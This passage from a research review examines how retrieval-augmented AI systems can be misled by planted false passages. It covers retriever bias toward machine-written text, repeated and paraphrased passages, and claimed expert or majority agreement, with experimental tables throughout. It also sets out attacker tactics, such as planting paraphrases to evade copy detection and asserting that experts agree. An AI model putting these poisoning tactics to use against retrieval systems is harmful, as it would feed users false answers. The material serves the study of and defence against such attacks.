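PPL(d) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_1 … w_(i−1)) )

Here n is the number of words (strictly, tokens) in document d, and p is the probability a language model assigns to each word given the words before it. A text in which every word had a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and more predictable text has a lower score. On Natural Questions, the human passages averaged 36.1, GPT-3.5's paraphrases 24.7 and Llama2's 19.4.

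Chen and colleagues then replaced the correct answer in each passage with a false one of the same grammatical kind, which gave them true and false versions by each author. They showed each reader a true passage and a false one, in both orders, and used its answer to identify which passage it had followed. The table shows how often each reader chose the true passage.

| Reader | Questions | Human passage true, own passage false | Own passage true, human passage false |
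|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | MS MARCO | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama2-70B | Natural Questions | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| Llama2-70B | MS MARCO | 67.3% | 68.0% |

In every row, the readers chose the truth about equally often whether or not it was in their own words, with a difference of less than one percentage point. If they had favoured their own text, they would have chosen the truth much more often when it was in their own words. This is the cleanest test of self-preference in either study, because the passages by the two authors had the same content.

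Chen and colleagues also conclude that readers favour factual passages, even on questions they can't answer unaided. They asked each model every question five times without a passage. On Natural Questions items that GPT-3.5 got wrong all five times, it still chose the true passage 59% of the time, and Llama2-70B did so 75% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models can infer the likely answer from patterns in their training. A simpler explanation may be that a false answer inserted into a passage about the true one can clash with the rest of the text, as in the clumsy substitutions that Xie and colleagues criticised. An attacker who has a model write the whole passage around the false answer avoids this clash.

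Where the two passages gave the same answer, the experimenters had to ask the model which one it had used, which is weaker evidence because a model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong. GPT-3.5 named its own passage over the human one 57% of the time on Natural Questions and 59% on MS MARCO, and Llama2-70B did so 52% and 41% of the time. Passage order affected GPT-3.5's answers more than who wrote the passage, and it named the first passage in over 70% of these trials.

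Some of the study's results fit its title less well. When both passages were false, GPT-3.5's preference for its own text over human text on Natural Questions rose from 57% to 64%. Llama2-70B's preference for its own text over GPT-3.5's rose from 48% to 68%.

Llama2-70B also preferred its own text when it scored passages one at a time for how well they would answer the question, as some systems do to re-order search results. On Natural Questions, it gave true human passages an average of 2.90 out of 5 and its own false ones 3.31. GPT-3.5 did the reverse, giving true human passages 3.27 and its own false ones 3.00. In a system that used Llama2-70B to re-order results, a false passage written by Llama2-70B might displace a true one before the system read the passages to answer the question.

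### Why the two experiments disagree

The main difference is how the machine-written passages were produced. Tan and colleagues had a model write each passage to answer the question, then paired it with a fragment of an encyclopedia article written for another purpose. Chen and colleagues had models paraphrase the human passage without tailoring it to the question, so the two versions were about equally direct and complete.

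Chen and colleagues also had the models write passages directly from a question and its correct answer, and compared these with the ordinary passages. GPT-3.5, which had been almost indifferent to its own paraphrases, preferred the tailored passage 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. Llama2-70B preferred it 38% and 57% of the time. The test used 100 passages, which is enough to establish GPT-3.5's preference. The reason for Llama2-70B's different behaviour is unclear, especially since the smaller Llama2 models had strongly favoured generated passages in the other experiment.

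On balance, the features of the text explain more of the disagreement than its authorship does. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a more recent test, supports this view. It compared ways of rewriting or shortening the same retrieved document, some of which used a language model. Some methods lost the part that contained the answer. Among methods that kept it equally often, whether a language model had produced the text did not predict the reader's accuracy. For three of the readers, the best methods without a language model came within one or two points of summaries by Gemma, a Google model. An apparent preference for text from the reader's own model family also disappeared in this comparison. But the test compared versions of the same document, not passages with conflicting answers, so it doesn't show how newer readers handle such conflicts.

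### Text labelled as human

Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, found that GPT-4, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B favoured a text less when told that a machine had written it. He gave the models ten documents per question, one of which contained the answer, and told them to cite their sources. He labelled each document as written by a human or by a language model, then swapped the labels without changing the text. The result is evidence against the idea that models favour machine-written text because of who wrote it, since the machine label should then have made them favour a text more.

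In the strictest version, people had written all ten documents, so only the labels differed. The table shows the results for 500 Natural Questions items. *Precision* is the share of citations that pointed to the document with the answer, and *recall* is how often the model cited that document.

| Reader | Label on the document with the answer | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
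| GPT-4 | Human | 69.1% | 74.0% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4 | Language model | 65.8% | 70.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | Human | 57.4% | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | Language model | 45.7% | 69.6% | 78.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Human | 52.3% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Language model | 44.8% | 71.8% | 77.2% |

The other nine documents always carried the opposite label. All three models cited the right document more often when it was labelled as human-written. The same happened when Llama-3 had rewritten all the documents, and when the human label was an invented personal name, though the effect was usually smaller with names.

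The labels changed the citations much more than the answers. GPT-4 was slightly more accurate when the label on the document containing the answer said "language model", and Abolghasemi found no consistent effect on correctness. The nine other documents didn't contain the answer, so the models had no false claim to choose. The result suggests that a human byline might make a system more likely to cite an attacker's planted page, which could make its answer look better supported. It doesn't show that the byline would make the system more likely to use the page's false claims in its answer.

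The preference for human labels is compatible with the findings on generated text, although Abolghasemi calls it a competing hypothesis. A reader can favour direct, complete passages, which machines often write, and also favour the word "human" in a label. Abolghasemi's unlabelled tests fit this interpretation. All three models answered slightly less accurately when Llama-3 had paraphrased the document containing the answer than when they saw the human original, so machine phrasing gave that document no advantage. Like the readers in both earlier experiments, these models date from 2023 and 2024.

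### Source bias in retrievers

Some retrievers, though not all, show a clearer preference for machine-written text. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had Llama2 rewrite every document in two collections, one of scientific abstracts and one of Wikipedia passages. Human annotators compared 50 pairs from each collection and almost always judged the two versions equally relevant to the question. Each retriever performed about equally well on the human-written and machine-written collections when it searched them separately. The researchers then mixed the two versions.

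When human-written and machine-written scientific abstracts were mixed, a retriever called ANCE put a relevant human-written one first for 15.3% of queries and a relevant machine-written one first for 24.7%. The researchers divide such gaps by the average of the two figures, which here gives (15.3 − 24.7) / 20.0, or −47%. All four retrievers based on neural networks favoured the machine versions in both collections. BM25, an older method that matches words, favoured the human versions by 24% on the abstracts and 17% on the Wikipedia passages, but showed no preference when ChatGPT had rewritten the abstracts. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes the preferences of word-matching methods as varying.

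Many systems pass the first results to a *re-ranker*, a slower model that puts them in a better order. The bias was stronger at this stage. When a re-ranker called monoT5 reordered BM25's results, it put a relevant human-written document first for 19.7% of queries and a relevant machine-written one first for 39.7%.

Dai and colleagues proposed that neural retrievers match machine-written text more easily because it is more predictable and contains less incidental material. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) also attribute the bias to low perplexity, which they argue leads retrievers to overrate a document's relevance.

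The most extensive test suggests that the bias comes from training retrievers on questions paired with passages that people have marked as relevant. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that contained human and machine versions of each passage. They compared the shares of the top five places that human and machine text held, giving more weight to higher places. The five retrievers trained mainly on such pairs favoured machine text on every dataset, although some of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models and retrievers trained without relevance labels gave mixed results, and some strongly favoured human text.

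When Huang and colleagues gave this relevance training to three of the retrievers trained without labels, all three shifted towards machine text. On MS MARCO, Contriever's score went from +0.28, a clear preference for human text, to +0.01. The researchers' explanation is that passages marked as relevant in the training data are more predictable, on average, than the rest of the collection. A retriever can therefore learn to treat predictability as a sign of relevance, which favours machine-written text.

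To test this, they trained further retrievers and varied only the source of the irrelevant examples. The average score was −0.02 when these were passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions, which made the relevant and irrelevant examples similarly polished. It was −0.11 when they came from the wider collection. This is good evidence for their account, although the change also made the training examples easier and produced a less accurate retriever. They don't claim that relevance training is the only cause. Perplexity was also only very weakly correlated with a passage's retrieval score (between −0.02 and −0.03), so predictability as they measured it can explain only a small part of the preference.

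The bias is moderate. On five of the datasets, the average scores of the retrievers with relevance training ranged from −0.09 to −0.15, which means machine-written passages held roughly 55% to 57% of the weighted top five places.

### What a poisoner gains

An attacker who knows the question gains little from source bias, because the retriever will usually return a passage written for that question anyway, as it did with the PoisonedRAG passages. Source bias could matter more to an attacker who knows only the general topic, since a small advantage might decide which of several similar passages reaches the reader. The effect would depend on the retriever, and machine-written text would be a disadvantage with some of those that Huang and colleagues tested.

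The potential gain is larger at the reader. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, a complete and direct false passage beat a genuine Wikipedia passage about four times in five. An attacker would probably succeed less often. The false answers were the models' own mistakes, which tend to be plausible, and an attacker who wants a specific answer may have to use a less plausible one. The genuine passages were also fragments, and a true passage that answered the question just as directly would presumably do better.

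Little of this gain seems to come from machine authorship itself. The health experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues also suggests this with a newer reader, since false documents that a model wrote from scratch misled GPT-5 far more often than harmful ones that a model had only rewritten. A language model lets an attacker easily produce many passages that address the question, state the false answer plainly and contain nothing that contradicts it. A careful human writer could also write such passages, and none of these experiments compared human and machine passages written to the same instructions.

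The attacker also doesn't seem to need the same model as the target system. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured passages written by much weaker models over retrieved text, and self-preference nearly vanished when Chen and colleagues held the content constant. Self-preference might matter more in attacks that feed a system's own outputs back into its corpus, because the same model then generates and processes the text without any effort by the attacker.

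## Repeated passages and majorities among them

A language model can write a false passage in seconds, so an attacker who can plant one passage on a question can often plant several. Three pages that give 1947 as the opening year of the Varnholt tramway might persuade a reader more than one page would. Whether they should depends on where each page got the date.

### Copies, paraphrases and independent passages

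Suppose a forum post says that the tramway opened in 1947. A site that reprints the post, perhaps with a line or two removed, has made a *copy*, and a site that rewords it has made a *paraphrase*. Neither adds evidence about the date, because each would give 1947 whether or not the post was right. A museum page that draws on the tramway's own records and a local history that draws on newspapers from 1931 are *independent*, because an error in one would not cause an error in the other. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) proposes checking this by tracing each source's support for a claim back to its "evidence root". Two articles that republish the same press release share a root, while two reporters who separately interview witnesses to the same event have different roots.

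The web contains many copies that no attacker planted. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, the most common causes were news-agency stories (52 pairs) and newspapers with the same owner (40), while 27 pairs were false matches. The paper's matching software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 paraphrases that three language models produced.

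Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* that models use information without keeping track of its origin, so a repeated text influences them as if it were new. They compare this to Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. Their account is theoretical and mostly concerns repetition in training data, but it predicts the same mistake with retrieved passages.

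### What agreement is worth

Following a majority is reasonable if the sources are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and that each source is right with probability r. Each independent source that supports an answer multiplies the odds of that answer by

r / (1 − r)

and each one that supports the other answer divides the odds by the same amount. A copy leaves them unchanged.

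With r = 0.7, the factor is 7/3. Suppose the reader receives three copies of the post that gives 1947 and two independent pages that give 1931. The three copies should count as one source, so the odds of 1947 are (7/3) / (7/3)² = 3/7, a probability of 0.30. A reader that counts every copy as a separate source gets (7/3)³ / (7/3)² = 7/3, a probability of 0.70, which would be correct if the three posts were independent.

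This calculation gives the planted post the same reliability as the genuine pages, since the reader doesn't know which one the attacker wrote. It also allows only two answers. When there are many possible wrong years, independent sources will rarely make the same mistake, so agreement between them is even stronger evidence, and mistaking copies for independent sources is an even worse error.

Many real sources are partly dependent, as when two historians separately read the same archive. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the exact combined weight of three agreeing reports from one source, each with a 65% chance of being right. The three are equivalent to three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the correlation between their being right is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if they are copies.

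They then gave models abstract puzzles that included all of these quantities and identified which reports shared a source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5, which ran without step-by-step reasoning, treated three copies as about 2.9 reports. Some current models can therefore discount copies when told how the reports are related. Retrieved passages rarely come with that information, so a reader would have to infer it from the text.

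### Paraphrases against distinct documents

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested repetition with real web text. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents from Google searches. Each question has about nine documents, split almost evenly between the two sides on average. Models received the most relevant paragraph from each document, without the document's web address or date.

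When four models read all the documents for a question, they agreed with the majority 68% to 73% of the time. This is limited evidence that they follow the majority, because they may have already agreed with it before reading. The documents changed only about 12% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers, and it agreed with the majority on 69% of questions after reading them, so it must have agreed on at least about 57% beforehand.

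In Naphade's other, more informative test, the models received only documents that opposed the answers they had given without any documents, up to ten for each of 200 questions. These were either distinct web texts or paraphrases of a single web text. The table shows how many answers changed and the average number of documents needed to change them.

| Reader | Changed by distinct documents | Changed by paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
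|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct documents did, but it took more texts. For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, and paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Naphade compares this to the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, and concludes that models favour redundant evidence over independent evidence when nothing contradicts it.

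That conclusion may be too strong. The average question had fewer than five documents on each side, and the paper doesn't say that the two conditions used equal numbers of texts. A model might have changed its answer at the seventh paraphrase on a question that had no seventh distinct document. A GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents came from the web, so the clearer, more direct prose that models tend to write could explain some of the difference. With 200 questions, the smallest gaps in the table could be due to chance for any one model, although the gaps for all four models are in the same direction.

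The totals also include answers that changed at the first text, before anything had been repeated. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answers after an average of 1.67 paraphrases, so at least a third of those changes came at the first text. The experiment suggests that models do not fully discount paraphrases, since further rewordings of one document kept changing answers. It is less convincing evidence that ten paraphrases are more persuasive than ten separate documents. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites another experiment in which diverse documents made answers much more accurate, but duplicates and paraphrases helped little.

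Repetition changed the models' answers much less often when Naphade first gave them one document supporting each answer. This setup is closer to an attack in which the attacker's passages appear beside genuine ones. Llama-3.1-70B now responded more to distinct documents than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases in certain tests.

The order of the documents had a small effect. With one document on each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep the answer it had given without documents when the document supporting that answer came first, and the other models showed the same tendency. The older Llama2-7B strongly favoured the later passage in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, so an attacker can't rely on one position working with every model.

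Naphade also asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine documents. Some of the misses may have occurred because several documents had almost the same influence. Still, an operator who asks a model which passage misled it will often get the wrong answer.

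### Does size protect a model?

Naphade claims that larger models are harder to move, using a measure called *plasticity*:

PL = (1/n) Σ |P(yes | q_i, D_i) − P(yes | q_i)|

Here n is the number of questions, and the two probabilities are of answering "yes" to question q_i with and without its documents D_i. The vertical bars keep opposite changes from canceling out. If documents move the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.8 on one question and from 0.8 to 0.2 on another, the average probability stays the same, but the plasticity is 0.6.

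The paper reports a plasticity of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, and describes the smaller model as about ten times more volatile. But these figures look like changes in the average answer. Llama's average probability of "yes" rose from 0.681 to 0.688, and DeepSeek's rose by 0.078, from 0.551 to 0.629. A mean absolute change can't be smaller than the change in the mean, so DeepSeek's 0.075 can't be the mean absolute change in the paper's formula if both figures cover the same questions. The tenfold gap may only mean that DeepSeek's answers moved mostly in one direction while Llama's moved in both.

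The paper also fits a curve of plasticity against model size, using ten Llama and Qwen models and 100 questions. Plasticity on the curve falls by about a fifth, from 0.147 at 8 billion parameters to 0.119 at 70 billion, with considerable scatter between models. In the main experiment, Qwen3-32B changed fewer of its answers than the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Larger models may be somewhat harder to sway, but these results don't establish a large effect.

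The paper's finding on reasoning has a similar weakness. Step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point, but larger changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

### A government source against a repeated claim

GroupQA left out publishers' names, which a reader might use to resist repetition. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether a reputable source can outweigh a repeated claim. It used fictional people, places and organisations so that models could not rely on facts learned in training. Each model saw two tables about the same entity that differed in one fact, such as a woman's date of birth, and chose between the two values. The sources were also fictional and included government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models,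 with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders.

They measured a *source preference*:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

P(A) is the probability that the model chooses the value in table A. If P(A) is 0.50 without source names and 0.62 when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without names removes any tendency to choose a value for reasons other than its source.

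All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one labelled as having no source. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The preference for larger circulations disappeared when the experimenters presented the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were not just responding to large numbers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

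The ranking mostly stayed the same when models could reply that the question couldn't be answered. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which source was more credible, the models agreed with one another more closely. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was significantly opposed to the one its answers had shown.

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against tables from social media accounts. Earlier experiments, including Xie and colleagues' work with GPT-4 and ChatGPT, had found that models follow the side with more passages. But an extra passage usually adds both another source and another appearance of the claim, so Schuster and colleagues tested the two separately. The table shows how much each arrangement changed the average source preference, compared with a single table from a single account.

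| Social media evidence | Appearances of the claim | Accounts named | Average shift, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts with a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| One account with the same table twice | 2 | 1 | 30.04 |
| Two accounts named above one table | 1 | 2 | 6.17 |

Repeating the same account's table had almost five times the effect of naming a second account. All 13 models switched to preferring the social media claim in both arrangements with a repeated table, but kept their original preference for the government when two accounts shared one table. This is nearly the reverse of what the independence calculation implies. An account adds no evidence by repeating itself. A second account could add some, although two accounts that post identical tables have probably copied them from somewhere.

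Most models preferred a repeated table with no source to a sourced table that appeared only once. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source, so naming a source partly counteracts it. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

These results clearly separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of sources, but the design made repetition unusually likely to influence the answer. The two values were equally plausible, the model had no knowledge of the subject, and it had to choose an answer without reasoning first. The closest real case is probably an obscure fact, such as the year a small-town tramway opened. For a well-known fact, the model's knowledge from training would counteract the repetition.

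### Repetition without opposing evidence

Metales and colleagues also tested how models respond when all the reports agree. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and gave each of four models one or more supposed news reports of each claim. Each model then had to say whether the claim was true. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Ten copies, ten outlets |
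|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 44% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 85% |

Three copies of a report from different outlets persuaded the two small models far more often than a single report did. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so its acceptance rate could hardly rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant, but the true-or-false format seems to have hidden part of the effect. When the model could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro may treat different wording as a sign of independent reporting, which an attacker can imitate with paraphrases.

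Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. phi4's acceptance rate after ten copies was still only 61% when the experimenters excluded answers that ended before reaching a verdict. For Llama 3.2, the longer prompt may explain part of the fall, because it also accepted fewer claims when three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports than when it saw the three copies alone.

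In *Whose Facts Win?*, repetition from a single account was enough to change Llama 3.2 3B's preference. Here, three copies from one outlet never persuaded the same model. The difference probably comes from the task. It takes less to sway a model that must choose between two equally plausible values than one that can reject a claim outright.

The models were much less likely to accept claims that contradicted well-known facts. Given three copies of a report, phi4 accepted 24% of these claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash 31% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%, compared with 6% or 7% without any report.

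Such differences between models make it risky to generalise from early research on illusory truth. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) found that a model rated statements as truer when they had already appeared in its prompt. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that this result came from a single model that is now obsolete, and says that repetition effects depend on the model. Both papers concern statements in prompts, not retrieved passages.

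### Several planted passages, or only one

An attacker who can plant several passages may gain at both retrieval and generation. Paraphrases of a passage that resembles the question will usually resemble it too, so they can fill more of the top k places and push out true passages. With k = 5, three planted passages are a majority. The PoisonedRAG results with five planted passages combine any repetition effect with the removal of nearly all opposing evidence, and don't show how much each contributed.

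Extra passages help an attacker most when a single passage leaves the reader model undecided. phi4 accepted few claims after one report and nearly all after three, while one report was enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Paraphrases seem to work better for the attacker than copies because they are harder to detect and persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro more often, although copies worked better on Llama 3.2. Genuine passages reduce the benefit of extra ones, as Naphade found when the prompt already contained both sides.

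The repetition effect is often an obstacle for an attacker who can plant only one passage. If three independent pages give 1931 and one gives 1947, each with the same reliability of 0.7, the probability that 1947 is correct is about 0.16. A reader that counts copies would favor the true date even if two of the three pages giving it had copied the third.

The attacker can still repeat the claim inside the passage, which worked well against GPT-4 in Li and colleagues' tests. The attacker can also write in the passage that other sources agree, without repeating the claim across passages. The choice of false answer may matter too, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models more often adopt an error from an outside source when it matches an answer they already treat as plausible.

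Other publishers may also supply the copies. In the news sample, 4,693 of the 12,243 groups of near-copies included at least three outlets, so a false story planted once in a news agency's feed or a shared publishing network could enter the corpus many times. A forum post about a tramway is unlikely to spread that way, but if no other page mentions the tramway's opening year, a single post may be enough to mislead a reader model that behaves like Gemini 2.5 Flash.

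## Claims that others agree

An attacker who can plant only one passage can write in it that many others believe the false answer. For example, a page might claim that transport historians agree the Varnholt tramway opened in 1947. This is *claimed agreement*. To create an actual majority, the attacker would need several passages, and the retriever would have to return each of them. With claimed agreement, the attacker can raise the number of historians from three to thirty by changing one word in the same passage.

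Work on misleading arguments usually distinguishes appeals to popularity from appeals to authority. *PCoT* (2025), a paper on detecting disinformation, describes the first as justifying an idea by saying that nearly everyone accepts it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) describes the second as insisting that a claim is true because an expert said so, without other support. A statement that experts agree combines the two. Such a statement isn't always a fallacy. Under the guidelines in *SLURG* (2025), annotators should not count a genuine scientific consensus as an appeal to authority.

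### Groups that all give the wrong answer

Two experiments on older models borrow their design from Solomon Asch, a psychologist who found in the 1950s that people often gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in the group had given it. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the model the last participant in a written dialogue, after one to nine others had chosen the same wrong answer. Of the factual questions, they kept only those the model answered correctly on its own.

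All the models tested sometimes gave the group's answer, and larger groups had more influence. When the earlier participants gave randomly chosen answers instead, adding participants barely affected the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, so the errors came from the participants' agreement and not from the dialogue format.

A model was less likely to conform when it had been confident in its original answer. Across 57 exam subjects, Llama-3-8B tended to conform more in those where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.777 between accuracy and conformity rate. This fits the earlier finding that plain false passages work best on obscure facts.

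Models conformed more when participants gave conversational replies, such as "I think it is Kings", than when they gave bare answers. Confident replies also increased conformity. Hesitant replies reduced it in Llama-3 and Gemma2 but increased it in Mistral and Qwen2.

In one variation, Zhu and colleagues replaced the separate answers with a line from the organiser saying that all the earlier participants had chosen that option. This nearly isolated the effect of claimed agreement, because the prompt still said the group was unanimous but no longer repeated the answer. The model conformed less, so some of its apparent deference to a majority was probably an effect of repetition.

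Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models, some of them much larger, on 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has five protocols. In the baseline, the model answers alone. In the others, six other agents answer first:

- **Correct Guidance:** the agents give the right answer.
- **Wrong Guidance:** they give a wrong answer.
- **Trust:** they are right in earlier rounds and wrong in the last one.
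- **Doubt:** they are wrong in earlier rounds and right in the last one.

The table shows the absolute change in each model's accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of each model's correct baseline answers that became wrong under Wrong Guidance.

| Model | Correct Guidance | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt | Correct answers lost, Wrong Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
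| Gemma2-27B | 24.1 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 38.6 | 39.7% |
| Llama3-70B | 4.5 | 2.2 | 25.5 | 44.7 | 14.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 16.1 | 17.5 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o | 13.2 | 14.9 | 22.6 | 13.0 | 24.4% |

Wrong Guidance is the most similar of these protocols to a poisoned passage. Weng and colleagues call the last column a conformity rate, but it counts any new error, whether or not the model chose the group's answer. Llama3-70B lost 14.7% of its correct answers, but its overall accuracy changed by only 2.2 points. It must therefore also have corrected some of its earlier mistakes, even though the group was always wrong, so much of its apparent conformity may be instability in its answers.

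The Doubt results are even harder to read as conformity, because the models were rejecting a majority that was right in the final round after being wrong earlier. Five large models lost an average of 47.2% of their correct answers under this protocol, more than under any other.

Larger models kept more of their correct answers. Under Wrong Guidance, Qwen2-7B lost 95.3% of its correct answers and Qwen2-72B lost 28.9%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

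### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, followed each yes-or-no question with a single sentence in which the user reported having asked one, three, five or nine others, who had all given the same answer. The others were domain experts, friends or other language models. The experimenters made the reported answer correct half the time, at random.

They tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 questions from each of three sets. BoolQ questions come with a passage to answer from, StrategyQA questions need several steps of reasoning, and ETHICS questions ask for moral judgments. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when told that nine others had given it. The first column of figures shows the range of the four models' error rates without this claim.

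| Questions | No claim | Nine other models | Nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| ETHICS | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Claiming that nine friends agreed had about the same effect as claiming that nine other models did. On BoolQ, either claim raised the tested models' error rate only a few points above its ordinary level, while claiming that nine experts agreed roughly tripled it. Larger groups had more influence, but who supposedly agreed mattered more than the fact of agreement.

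For Llama 3.3 on BoolQ, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the change in the log-odds of the reported answer. When nine experts were wrong, the log-odds moved towards their answer by 7.97 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. Nine friends moved them by 2.31, a factor of about 10. By the earlier calculation for independent sources, nine experts who were each right 71% of the time would justify the larger shift. That shift would therefore not be absurd if the nine experts existed, although the comparison is loose because a model's probabilities may be badly calibrated.

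In a second experiment, one person disagreed with one language model. The model being tested changed few of its answers (7% on BoolQ when the person was an expert). When it did change an answer on BoolQ, it moved towards the expert 91% of the time, but towards a friend only 40%.

Even one expert's endorsement can have a large effect. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added a line to exam questions saying which answer a person favoured, and varied the person's qualifications. For a small DeepSeek-R1 model on medical questions, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when attributed to a first-year student and by 35.6 when attributed to a board-certified physician. Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others. But they read the answer from the model's probabilities for each option, without letting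 it write out its reasoning, so they didn't test whether reasoning helps.

Newer models seem less swayed by labelling another assistant as an expert. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave models a question with an excerpt meant to settle it, then showed them another assistant's opposing answer. In their cleanest test, the assistant was either anonymous or labelled a specialist, but its two-sentence argument stayed the same. The specialist label made GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reverse their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often. Across four newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini-3.6-Flash, GPT-5.6-terra and Grok-4.5), the increase was 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 3.3.

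Current models still differ in how they respond to the specialist label. When the other assistant gave no argument, the label made GPT-5.6-terra reverse 6.8 points more often, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly reversed at all. Both experiments used a single specialist, so they measure deference to expertise rather than to a claimed majority.

### What the user says and what the retriever finds

In most of these experiments, the claim appeared in the conversation or with the question. A reader might give the same claim less weight in a retrieved passage. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, found this difference and call it *authority bias*. They gave each reader two passages that differed mainly in the answer they supported, one presented as part of the user's message and the other as retrieved from a database. The table shows how often the reader answered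 wrongly, depending on which passage was false and which came first.

| Reader | User's false, user's first | Retrieved false, user's first | User's false, retrieved first | Retrieved false, retrieved first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 12.4% | 6.8% | 11.6% | 5.4% |
| Gemma | 24.3% | 11.4% | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama2-7B | 20.6% | 8.5% | 24.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama2-13B | 14.7% | 9.7% | 16.1% | 7.2% |
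| Mistral | 15.5% | 4.1% | 19.8% | 2.5% |
| Vicuna | 20.1% | 18.6% | 32.8% | 9.7% |

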